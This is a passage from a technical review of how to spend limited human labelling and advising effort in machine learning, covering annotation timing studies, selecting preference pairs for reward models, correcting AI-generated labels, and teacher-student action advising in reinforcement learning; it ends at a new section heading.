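This is the gain-per-minute idea again, with the benefit measured as the expected fall in uncertainty about the boundary. Recalculating the benefit before every question would take too much computing, but the relative information from different question types stayed nearly constant during learning, so a few early calculations were enough.

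Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people recruited online as they picked or ranked words. Of the 101 participants, 83 passed the attention checks for picking and 63 passed those for ranking. With n words on the screen, picking took about 4.01 + 0.63n seconds and ranking about −0.32 + 4.41n seconds. The researchers simulated the learning itself, so no participant trained a classifier by ranking words.

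The next table multiplies their count of the answers needed for 75% accuracy by their estimated response times. The algorithm chose the words in all three cases.

| Question | Answers needed | Seconds per answer | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 |
| Pick and label one of four | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking four words cuts the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, which makes it slightly slower than picking one. Ranking ten words, the largest set considered, had the highest information rate. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that their rule reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning from labels alone.

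The 57% saving depends on times that nobody measured. The participants worked with two to eight words, so the time for ranking ten is an extrapolation. The 4.37 seconds for a single label also appears to be extrapolated, because extending both fitted lines down to one word and averaging the results gives exactly that number. If people could label a word in less than about 1.9 seconds, the saving would disappear. That speed seems possible when the words are familiar and people only have to choose between two buttons.

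Ranking may also be easier to get wrong. More people failed the attention checks for ranking than for picking, although a ranking can be wrong in more ways than a pick can. The simulated answers reflect people's disagreements about words, but not the accidental mistakes they make when putting words in order.

One of their checks is more favourable to active learning. Questions the algorithm chose early, midway and late in training took equally long to answer when the number of words was the same. Single words probably leave less room for hidden difficulty than clauses in an unfamiliar language. However, the check did not include randomly chosen words, so it cannot rule out a difference in answering time between those and the words the algorithm chose.

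### Mental effort

Two questions that take equally long to answer can differ in how tiring they are. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared four kinds of request in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021). Half of their 144 participants worked on a game about landing a spacecraft and half on image captions. In the game, each person flew the craft, gave a recorded flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two flights, and marked the best part of a flight. The caption tasks followed the same pattern, from writing a caption to marking the parts of an image that best justified one.

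In both the game and the caption task, people rated marking the best part as the most mentally demanding and most frustrating, and it took them longest. In the game, choosing between two flights took longer than judging one or flying the craft, and people were less confident in their choices. Flying the craft and writing a caption were among the easiest to use even though they allow the most freedom. Koppol and colleagues had expected requests with more possible responses to be harder, but people presumably don't consider every possible flight before pressing a key.

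Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load indirectly, by asking people to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions are supposed to indicate higher load. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking parts of an image, even though they had rated that request hardest and liked it least. A designer who relied on reaction times alone would therefore have picked it. People may have reacted faster because they spent longer on this request and so had more opportunity to watch the circle.

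The participants answered only five questions of each kind, and the study did not measure whether tiring requests produce worse training data. Still, it is evidence against the common assumption that people find a request easier when it requires less input.

### Clicks and the time between them

The same assumption is common in image segmentation, where a person outlines objects such as tumours or cells and then corrects the outlines a program proposes. Researchers often measure the effort in clicks. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether fewer marks mean less work.

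In a 2019 experiment by Benenson and colleagues, people corrected outlines in three rounds of up to four clicks each. A round still took about four seconds when they looked and clicked nothing. Rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three, and later rounds took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. Counting clicks leaves out this time spent looking, just as counting hints leaves out the hour a teacher spends watching students play.

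Simulated clicks can also understate the work. RClicks collected 475,544 real clicks and used them to build a more realistic simulated user. With this user, programs needed about 5% to 29% more clicks to reach the same quality than in standard simulations. CEREALS, a method that chooses image regions to label partly by predicted effort, needed about half as many clicks as uncertainty sampling on street scenes. This clearly supports taking effort into account when choosing regions, but the labels came from existing data and nobody timed people doing the labelling.

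Studies that measure annotation time have so far been small. A physician outlining hearts with RootPainter3D, a program that learns from each correction, averaged 122 seconds per case on the last ten of 933 cases, against 421 seconds by hand. By then the program had learned from more than 900 earlier cases, so the 71% saving is weak evidence of the time saved over the whole project. With the original RootPainter, two annotators spent equal time either correcting the program's errors or labelling images densely. Correction led to slightly higher scores on new images, but the difference was not statistically significant.

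People also spend time waiting for the program to update. In a 2003 study of Crayons, an early tool for painting examples onto images, ten users trained a classifier to recognise skin. They finished in three to four minutes with one learning algorithm and in more than ten with another. The first algorithm took longer over each update, but users finished sooner because it generalised better and they had less to correct.

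Two programs that take the same annotation time can differ in how accurately they label the current images and how well they perform on new ones. Sporring describes a test in which five people outlined organoids, small lab-grown tissues, with CellPose and a version of Segment Anything adapted for microscopy. They worked equally fast with both. The outlines they finished with CellPose were somewhat more accurate, at 0.76 against 0.72, but on new images the adapted Segment Anything scored 0.51 against CellPose's 0.42. A laboratory with one batch of images to finish would choose CellPose, while one that expects many more batches would probably choose the adapted Segment Anything.

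## Which language-model outputs people should judge

People who help train a language model often judge what the model has written, rather than supplying the correct answer themselves as a linguist does when labeling a clause. Typically they see a prompt with two answers and say which is better. Developers use many of these preference pairs to train a reward model, a second program that predicts people's choices by scoring each answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. People can also mark single steps in the model's reasoning as right or wrong. A language model writes much faster than anyone can read, so somebody has to decide which answers are worth judging.

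### Two reasons for a 50:50 prediction

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. If the answers score r1 and r2, the chance that a person prefers the first is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

The probability p depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives p = 0.88, and a gap of 0 gives p = 0.5. During training, the program adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, *RLTHF*, 2025).

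Uncertainty sampling would pick the pairs with p closest to 0.5. Two equally good summaries of the same article have p = 0.5 exactly, so no pair is more uncertain. But it doesn't matter which one is chosen, because both serve the reader equally well. A hundred more labels would split about evenly and leave the prediction unchanged.

The prediction can also be 0.5 because the reward model was trained on too little data. Suppose two answers concern an obscure area of tax law, and the gap is equally likely to be 3 or −3. One answer is clearly better, but the data don't show which. Choosing blindly loses 3 points of reward half the time, or 1.5 on average. After one person compares the answers, the chance of choosing the worse one drops to about 5% and the expected loss to 0.14.

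Both pairs start with one bit of uncertainty about what a person will choose. For the tax answers, about 0.72 of that bit comes from not knowing the gap. More labels can remove this reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty. The other 0.28 comes from inconsistent human choices and would remain even if the gap were known exactly. This irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty makes up the whole bit for the two summaries. One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several reward models on different samples of the data. They should all predict about 0.5 for the summaries, but some will predict a strong preference for one tax answer and some for the other.

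Two answers can have equal scores even when the people using the system care which one they get. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, p is again 0.5, but someone who gets the wrong one is worse off. The basic Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score for everybody, so it cannot distinguish this case from two equally good summaries. More labels of the same kind won't help either, but recording who made each choice might.

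### Convincing wrong solutions

A reward model can be confident and wrong, like a classifier that has never seen some kind of hate speech. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to catch such cases in mathematics. The team, at OpenAI, was working on a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. To train it, people marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

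Lightman and colleagues sent labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, which a program can check. In nearly every such solution, the reward model must have misjudged at least one step. Solutions with obvious errors would have wasted the labellers' time. The finished reward model picked a correct solution from a large set of attempts on 78.2% of the 500 test problems.

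*Let's Verify Step by Step* estimated that labelling mostly convincing wrong solutions was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of those chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong solutions and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Collecting a second large set of human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers had their largest reward model label the solutions and used its labels to train much smaller reward models. The estimate compares the slopes of two lines fitted to the results with and without selection.

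The simulation counts solutions but not reading time, so the saving in hours would be smaller if convincing mistakes take longer to find than glaring ones. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selector as labels came in, which they had done during the real data collection, but in the simulation this was unstable and brought no improvement.

Later work has tried to avoid most human labelling. Some methods estimate the quality of a step by having a language model finish the solution from that step many times and looking at the final answers. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that such methods judge steps only indirectly, and that locating the first error remains difficult on recent benchmarks. It uses symbolic verification to construct solutions with a known first error. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes other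 work that trains step-checkers with formal verification tools instead of human annotation. It also notes that whether a single action was correct is often less clear for AI agents than in mathematics. Human judgement would be most useful there, but Lightman and colleagues' rule for finding convincing mistakes works only when a program can check the answer.

### Correcting an AI's labels

An AI judge can compare two answers for a tiny fraction of what a person costs, so a project can have an AI label most pairs and send only some to people. A human label improves on the AI's only if the AI is wrong about that pair and the person is right. If the AI is right three times out of four, people can at best repeat its label on about three out of four randomly chosen pairs.

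RLTHF, developed by Xu and colleagues at Microsoft, tries to find the pairs of answers that an AI has mislabelled. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. For each pair, the program subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the answer GPT-4o preferred, then sorts the pairs by this difference, largest first. At the top, the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred answer much higher, and the label is usually right. Towards the bottom, the difference is close to zero or negative, which means the label fits poorly with the patterns in the rest of the data. The labels at the very bottom are assumed to be wrong and reversed automatically, and people label the pairs just above them.

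The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels the program classifies as reliable, leaving out a band of doubtful ones. The cycle then repeats. Spreading the human labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once. To save effort, Xu and colleagues ran the process on a random quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label the rest.

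They tested it on two public collections. HH-RLHF has 161,000 comparisons of assistant answers, and TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People labelled roughly 9,700 pairs (6%) in the first and 6,500 (7%) in the second. Accuracy at predicting preferences on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. Starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini, with 10% human labels, gave almost the same accuracy as starting from GPT-4o.

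Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's answer to the answer the model gave before preference training.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with RLTHF's choice of pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
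| People only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

In the accuracy tests, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much per human label as labeling randomly chosen examples did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. The random labels must have added only about one percentage point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR. This makes sense, because if the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, replacing 6% of its labels at random corrects only about 1.5% of all the labels.

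But better targeting cannot explain the whole difference. Accuracy rose by 15 points, and correcting 6% of the labels could have added at most 6 points, even if the AI had got every one of them wrong. The rest must come from what RLTHF does with the labels afterwards. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. The same amount of targeted human labelling without the repetition and filtering reached only 75.8%, and repetition and filtering without any human labels reached 75.7%.

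Xu and colleagues describe a random baseline that simply mixed human labels into the AI's. A fair comparison would repeat and filter the randomly chosen human labels in the same way. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a small number of human labels can help a lot in a carefully cleaned data set, but not how much the choice of pairs contributes.

The human labels also came from the existing collections, but Xu and colleagues had altered them using a reward model. They trained the model on all the original human choices, then reversed the choices it disagreed with, 25% on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. They treated the result as the truth because they believed both collections contain many annotation errors. Training on the altered labels did produce better language models. By that standard, though, the original annotators were right only about 75% and 80% of the time, hardly better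 than GPT-4o, so people of the same reliability would have had little to correct. Xu and colleagues expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to judge, but they did not test this with people.

Some hard cases can go to a stronger AI first. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model handles most comparisons and sends those it is uncertain about to a stronger language model, whose verdicts immediately guide training. If people judge only the pairs that remain after this step, those pairs will be harder on average.

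### A few hundred labels from experts

In August 2025, Google Research published *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, an account of using experts to label confusing advertisements. A blog summary with the same title (2025) explains the procedure. A language model with little or no training for the task first sorts a large pool of ads into positive and negative. A program then groups similar ads and looks for nearly identical ones with opposite labels. Experts label these ads, the model trains on their answers, and the cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

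Plain percentage agreement would be misleading here. If 95% of ads are harmless, two people who each flag 5% of them at random will agree on about 90%. The program therefore tracks Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, agreement on 95% of the ads would give a κ of only 0.47.

The baseline was a model trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. With 250 to 450 expert labels, the model's agreement with experts was 55% to 65% better. That is about 220 to 400 times fewer labels, so the 10,000 in the title cannot come from this comparison. The smaller set also had both better labellers and better-chosen examples, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Having experts label 450 random ads would have shown how much the choice of examples contributed. If problem ads were as rare as in the example above, a random 450 would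 contain only about 22 of them, so selection probably helped.

Google's rule, like RLTHF and the search for convincing wrong solutions, relies on a contradiction. If two nearly identical ads have opposite labels, at least one label is usually wrong. In all three cases, a program can detect a probable mistake without relying on the model's own uncertainty.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active and random selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and in the online version the model writes new answers to compare as it learns. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts from two public collections, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. AI judges, from small reward models to GPT-5, supplied all the labels.

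Their active rule first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable. Among those, it takes the pairs of answers with the largest difference in reward, as implied by the model's own probabilities. Because the rule tends to avoid equally good answers, ties cannot explain why it failed. It did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model to the original. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, random selection did better for every model. Active selection also made each cycle of choosing and training take about 20 times as long. The extra computing time could be worthwhile if it saved experts' hours, but it did not do so here.

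Active selection did seem to help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Under random selection, some training runs badly damaged its general abilities, and its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. Active selection kept the losses below half a point. The differences were much smaller for the two sturdier models in the same test, and the paper's abstract downplays the benefit.

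Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the overall result. First, modern language models already contain most of the knowledge they need, so training mainly adjusts their style, and almost any sample of prompts is enough for that. Second, the model being trained has just generated the answers itself, so nearly all of them are relevant to what it needs to learn.

This is compatible with the RLTHF result, even though both studies used HH-RLHF, because targeting can help much more when people correct existing labels than when they supply the first ones. In RLTHF, every pair already has an AI label, and a random human label usually repeats it. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, no pair has a label until the program selects it, so a random choice always adds new information.

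Other studies suggest further reasons why results differ. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, each with active and with random selection. Active selection was clearly better with three, failed with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network, and made no difference with the paper's own method. So even if asking about uncertain pairs is a sound idea, it may fail because the uncertainty estimates are poor. *RewardUQ* (2026) suggests that most earlier studies of uncertainty in reward models would have done better if they had started from a model already tuned for scoring answers instead of a general-purpose one.

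The size of the budget can also change the ranking. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF in batches of 50 pairs. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but caught up by the end. D-optimal design, a statistical method that spreads its choices to estimate all of a model's parameters, did well early and then stopped improving. The paper's own rule, which combines the two signals, beat both. This also qualifies the argument about ties, because a close pair may be worthless in itself, but labeling it can still help the reward model score other pairs if the pair involves something the model has not yet learned.

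*ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. Its method selects pairs by how strongly each would change the model. Without a correction, this measure favours pairs with longer answers, much as uncertainty sampling favoured long clauses in Uspanteko. *ActiveDPO* also found that a set of pairs that suits one language model may suit another much less, so the pairs a company pays people to label for its current model may be less useful for training the next one.

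*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) provides a more even way to compare selection rules. Several language models answer each prompt, the program estimates a range for each answer's reward, and an interchangeable selection rule picks two answers to compare. The paper tests the rules on both the reward model and the language model trained from the same data. Testing both matters because one can improve without the other. With the weakest judge in Oh and colleagues' experiments, trained models often won over 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

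Random selection is therefore the sensible default for new preference pairs until a targeting rule beats it on the same model with the same kind of labels. It takes almost no effort and gives a representative sample, which people can also use to check the AI judges.

### Has active learning become obsolete?

Researchers who work with text mostly think they still need labelled data. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 of them between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 138 who had at some time been short of labelled data, 94% agreed that such shortages are still a limiting factor, and 80% agreed that many problems will still require training on labelled examples. Only 30% considered AI-generated training data a viable solution for their own tasks.

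The 63 respondents who had used active learning described 33 projects since 2020 in which people did the labelling. They considered 91% of the projects successful, but active learning effective in only 67%. They would use it again in 28 of the 33 cases. Uncertainty sampling was still the most common rule for choosing what to label. Among respondents who had never tried active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setup to be too much work, and 14% doubted that it works at all. The main obstacles were complicated setup, uncertain savings and unsuitable tools, much the same as in a similar survey from 2009.

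Romberg and colleagues emailed 601 people who had published on active learning, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Only two of the projects used models with more than a billion parameters, so the answers provide little evidence about choosing preference pairs for large language models. Several respondents expected AI to take over part of the labelling, but Romberg and colleagues warn that its reliability is unsettled. They cite a 2025 study by Baumann and others in which labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in over a third of cases.

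The 67% is also a matter of opinion, because a team that labels its data once, with active learning, can't compare the result with what the same hours spent on random examples would have achieved. Romberg and colleagues found that people could not reliably estimate the savings beforehand either, and that 39% of the projects stopped when the budget ran out.

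## Giving a learning agent advice under a fixed budget

A teacher can advise a program while it learns a game by trial and error, rather than judging finished work as someone comparing two answers does. The program makes hundreds of moves in a row, and the teacher can step in to tell it which move to make. The program makes that move, collects whatever reward follows and learns from it as it would from any other move. The teacher and the program only need to have the same moves to choose from. If the right move isn't among them, somebody has to add it, which is a separate task from giving advice.

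Suppose the teacher can give advice 1,000 times and the student will face a million decisions. The teacher must then pick about one decision in a thousand to advise on. Researchers have mostly studied this choice using programs as both teacher and student, where the teacher has already learned the game.

### When the student asks

Many reinforcement-learning programs keep an action value for every move in every state, which estimates the total reward from making that move and then following the program's policy. In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) had the learning program, or student, ask for advice when its confidence was low. He measured confidence as the difference between the student's highest and lowest action values in the current state. A small difference suggests that the student has not learned which move is best.

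But the values can also be close because the moves are about equally good, just as a reward model can predict 50:50 for two equally good summaries. Early in training, the agent's action values are also poor estimates, so they are an unreliable basis for deciding when to ask.

### When the teacher decides

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, took the same difference but calculated it from the teacher's action values, and they gave advice where it was large. They called it the importance of a state:

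I(s) = highest action value in s − lowest action value in s

In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by four ghosts. The values in this example are invented. In a quiet corridor, going left is worth 1,510 points and going right 1,500, so the importance is 10. At a junction beside a ghost, going up towards a power pellet, which makes the ghosts temporarily edible, is worth 1,700 points. Going left is worth 1,650 and going right, into the ghost, is worth 1,300, so the importance is 400. A teacher with a threshold of 200 would give no advice in the corridor and advise going up at the junction.

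Advice there can gain at most 400 points. It gains all 400 if the student was about to go right, but only 50 if the student was about to go left, and it is wasted if the student was already going up. Importance therefore limits how much advice can help, while the chance that it helps at all depends on what the student would have done without it.

Torrey and Taylor compared four rules:

- Early advising gives advice in the first states the student meets, until the budget runs out.
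- Importance advising gives advice only in states above the threshold.
- Mistake correcting has the student announce its move. The teacher gives advice only if the state is above the threshold and the move differs from its own choice.
- Predictive advising does the same without the announcement. After each game, the teacher trains a classifier on the student's moves and uses it to guess the next ones.

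In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, and the student agents trained for 1,000 games. Some students used 16 simple features to represent the maze and could reach about 2,600 points a game. Others used seven carefully engineered features and could reach about 3,800. Random play earns 250. Torrey and Taylor measured learning speed by the area under each learning curve, averaged over at least 30 trials.

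When teacher and student had the same features and learning algorithm, mistake correcting worked best, followed by predictive advising, importance advising and early advising. For the weaker students, predictive advising matched mistake correcting, and even early advising helped a lot. For the stronger students, early advising was no better than no advice, and spreading the advice out helped. Their best versions of importance advising, predictive advising and mistake correcting used up the budget over 20, 60 and 100 games. The weaker students did best when they got most of the advice within ten games.

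Predicting mistakes works only if the predictions are accurate. The classifier correctly predicted 79% to 86% of the student's moves when teacher and student had the same features. When a seven-feature teacher advised a 16-feature student, accuracy dropped to 61% and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. When a 16-feature teacher advised a seven-feature student, the teacher was the weaker player, but its corrections helped the student, which went on to outperform it.

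The other test, with a budget of 100 pieces of advice, was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. No single move wins or loses. Mistake correcting and importance advising tended to have small advantages. The classifier predicted only 44% to 59% of moves correctly, against 33% by chance, and predictive advising no longer beat importance advising.

These comparisons somewhat favor the importance rules. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for every teacher-student pair and reported the best, whereas early advising has nothing to tune. They also included no baseline that gave advice at random times. Early advising uses up its budget almost immediately, so some of the advantage of importance advising may come from giving advice later, which randomly timed advice would also do.

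### The cost of watching

Torrey and Taylor hoped that game-playing programs would one day teach people, so their budget mainly represents the student's limited patience, and they did not count the teacher's time. But a teacher that saves its advice for important states has to check every state the student visits until the budget runs out. Amir, Kamar and colleagues object in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016) that people can't be expected to watch this closely, and that having to do so would remove much of the benefit of automation.

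They measured monitoring effort in two ways, by the number of states the teacher had to examine and by how long the teaching went on. Which matters more depends on the job. Someone riding in a self-driving car is there anyway, so how often they have to pay attention matters more. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot will care more about how long the teaching takes.

The experiments again used Pac-Man and a program as the teacher. The student first played 100 games alone. In teacher-started schemes, the teacher watched continuously. In student-started schemes, it looked only when the student asked. The student asked under one of three conditions: its action values were far apart, they were close together (Clouse's rule), or the state was unlike any it had seen before. In joint schemes, the student asked for attention and the teacher decided whether advice was worthwhile. After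 giving advice, the teacher kept watching until the student no longer needed help.

The student learned more when the teacher started the advice and corrected only mistakes in important states than under any other teacher-started or student-started rule. It averaged 3,056 points after 200 games, compared with 2,688 under the next best of these rules. The table shows how much the teacher had to watch. Its hours assume a made-up pace of one second per state.

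| Scheme | States examined | Hours at one second each | Games until the budget ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher watches and corrects important mistakes | 72,382 | 20.1 | 90 |
| Student asks in unfamiliar states | 6,359 | 1.8 | under 40 |
| Student asks in states it considers important, teacher corrects important mistakes | 64,711 | 18.0 | 140 |

One passage in the paper gives 50 games instead of 90 for the first scheme, but 90 fits a later passage, which puts the gap between the first scheme and the joint scheme at 50 games.

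The student learned as well under the joint scheme as under constant watching, and the teacher watched 11% fewer states. This saves a person little effort, especially since the teaching took 50 games longer. The student asked for attention about half the time. Its choices of when to ask were still better than chance, since a student that asked at random at the same rate learned less and took up more of the teacher's attention.

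The saving was much larger when the student had already played 300 games alone. The joint scheme then required examining about 92,000 fewer states than constant watching, and the teaching took only ten games longer. By then the student was better at recognising important states, but it also had less to gain from advice.

Clouse's rule did worse than asking at random when it was used as the first half of a joint scheme. The student asked in places like the corridor, where it couldn't tell which move was best because the moves were about equally good. The teacher looked at the state, saw that it was unimportant and gave no advice, so its attention was wasted.

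Asking in unfamiliar states also did worse than chance in the main experiment, but it worked better for a student that had practised in a maze without power pellets. That student had never learned to eat ghosts and didn't improve without advice. States near power pellets were new to it and important, so unfamiliarity was a useful signal.

Amir and colleagues expect importance to be a poor guide where mistakes are easy to undo, as when a robot maps new territory, and think uncertainty may work better there. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, got better results when the agent asked for advice while uncertain than with importance advising, in a grid world and in Pong. They estimated uncertainty by modifying the learning algorithm, not from the difference between action values. Clouse may therefore have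 been right to use uncertainty but measured it badly.

Saving advice can conflict with saving the teacher's attention. When the student announced its moves, the teacher stopped giving advice on moves that were already right, and the student learned faster. But the advice budget then lasted longer, so the teacher spent longer watching.

A student can also use each piece of advice more than once. *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) lets students choose between exploring, asking for advice and repeating earlier advice. The method significantly outperformed existing methods without reuse, and repeating old advice takes no extra teacher time.

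### Good players and good advisers

The teacher's action values are based on the player continuing to follow the teacher's policy, but a student that gets one piece of advice goes straight back to its own. If the teacher recommends a risky route that works only with twenty more good moves, the student may take the first step and then get caught.

In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) tested whether the best player is also the best teacher. They trained six Pac-Man programs that differed in how they weighed immediate against later rewards. Each program then advised five kinds of student on every fourth move, up to 1,000 times. On their own, the best player averaged 3,634 points and the worst 2,493. Yet the worst player was one of the two most helpful teachers, and it improved every kind of student. Another teacher made one kind of student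 significantly worse.

The two most helpful teachers were also the most consistent players. Fachantidis and colleagues measured consistency by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a player's scores divided by their average. It was 0.28 for both teachers, 0.33 for the best player, and up to 0.48 for the others. A consistent player presumably makes moves that turn out reasonably well whatever comes next.

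The evidence for consistency as a general criterion is weaker. In a second experiment, 30 teachers trained with identical settings each advised a standard student. The student's score had a correlation of −0.3 with the teacher's coefficient of variation and 0.3 with the teacher's average score, though the latter just missed statistical significance. By these figures, consistency and skill both predict good teaching weakly and about equally well. Still, *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026) supports the main point for language models, reporting that the model with the best benchmark results is not necessarily the best teacher.

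### Learning when to advise

The threshold in importance advising needs tuning for each student. Fachantidis and colleagues tried to replace it with a method they called Q-Teaching, in which the teacher learns by reinforcement when to give advice. It has two options at every step, to advise or to stay silent, and it takes into account how much of the budget is left and how far the student has got. Silence earns nothing. Advice earns

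reward = value of the advised move − value of a comparison move

with both values taken from the teacher's own estimates. In one version the comparison is the student's intended move. At the invented junction, advice to a student about to go left would earn 50, and advice to one about to go right would earn 400. The other version uses the worst available move, so it earns 400 either way.

The table gives the student's average score over 1,000 training games. Zimmer's method is an earlier learned rule. The weaker student had 16 features and the stronger student had seven, the same as Torrey and Taylor's students.

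| Rule | Teacher knows the student's intended move | Weaker student | Stronger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Q-Teaching, worst move | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Q-Teaching, worst move | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Q-Teaching, student's move | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |
| Zimmer's method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |
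| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |

Early advising achieved 64% of the best rule's gain for the weaker student, which benefited from almost any advice, but only 9% for the stronger one. Careful targeting therefore matters most once a student is fairly good, because most of its moves are already right and advice given at random usually changes nothing.

For the stronger student, knowing its intended move mattered more than any refinement of the rule. Mistake correcting, which uses that knowledge, raised the student's average by 350 points. The best rule without it raised the average by 83, and none of those rules was significantly better than no advice. A person watching a robot arm can often see where it is heading, but can't see a game-playing student's next move until the student makes it.

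Q-Teaching did about as well as the other rules, but tuned mistake correcting was significantly better for the stronger student. Each teacher learned over 500 teaching sessions, with 18 to 42 student games per session for Q-Teaching and 1,000 for Zimmer's method. No human expert could teach that many beginners, so a project would have to train such a rule with a simulated expert first, and the rule might not suit the real one.

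### A few steps from a larger model

A similar problem comes up when a small language model (the student) learns from a larger one that is expensive to run (the teacher) how to work as an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. The student usually starts by imitating complete demonstrations, but its own mistakes soon take it into situations that no demonstration covers, as with robots. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the student begin a task and has the teacher take over at a randomly chosen step. The student then trains on the teacher's steps as well as the original demonstrations.

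One comparison covered three ways of spending the teacher's budget. The teacher can take over for a few steps, with every step kept for training. It can carry on to the end of the task, with only successful runs kept, as in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2026). Or it can take over only in tasks the student has failed, again keeping only successful runs. Discarded runs still cost money, so counting only the training examples understates the spending.

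The teacher was a program in all three test settings, and Ye and colleagues measured its use in dollars or in the amount of text it generated. On HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, two teacher steps per attempt gave accuracy 0.5 percentage points higher than the best set of full demonstrations, at 20% lower cost. On 70 command-line tasks, three steps gave a gain of 5.4 points at 83% lower cost, though the plausible range for the gain is 0.4 to 10.4 points. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, stopping the teacher after five steps used 22% less teacher output than letting it continue to the end. Accuracy was 1.8 points lower, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

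An early abstract of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* concluded that a teacher's budget can be better spent on many of the student's own situations than on longer or more heavily filtered runs. The later version gives stronger support for one kind of filtering, in which the teacher takes over only after the student fails. This cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld, compared with having the teacher finish every attempt. It also lowered HotpotQA accuracy by 0.48 points, but most of that loss disappeared when the student trained on only the first three teacher steps of each run. Ye and colleagues suspect that the teacher is often struggling too by the late steps of long runs.

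Taking over after failures applies mistake correcting to whole tasks, and it needs a reliable way to tell that an attempt has failed. The command-line training tasks had no automatic check, so Ye and colleagues couldn't test it there. In the tasks where they could, the teacher took over at a random step, which might come well before or long after the student's mistake. A rule that located the mistake might save more effort.

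Very short takeovers were inefficient. On the command-line tasks, going from one teacher step to three raised the score by 7.8 points and the total cost by only 11%. Before its first step, the teacher has to process everything the student has done, and the next two steps add little work. Torrey and Taylor's budget counts every piece of advice equally, so it omits this initial work. A person would also have to catch up first, probably with more effort. An engineer who has spent ten minutes working out how an agent broke a server should usually stay in control for the next few commands.

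## Choosing where experts should add new actions: Expected Local Improvement

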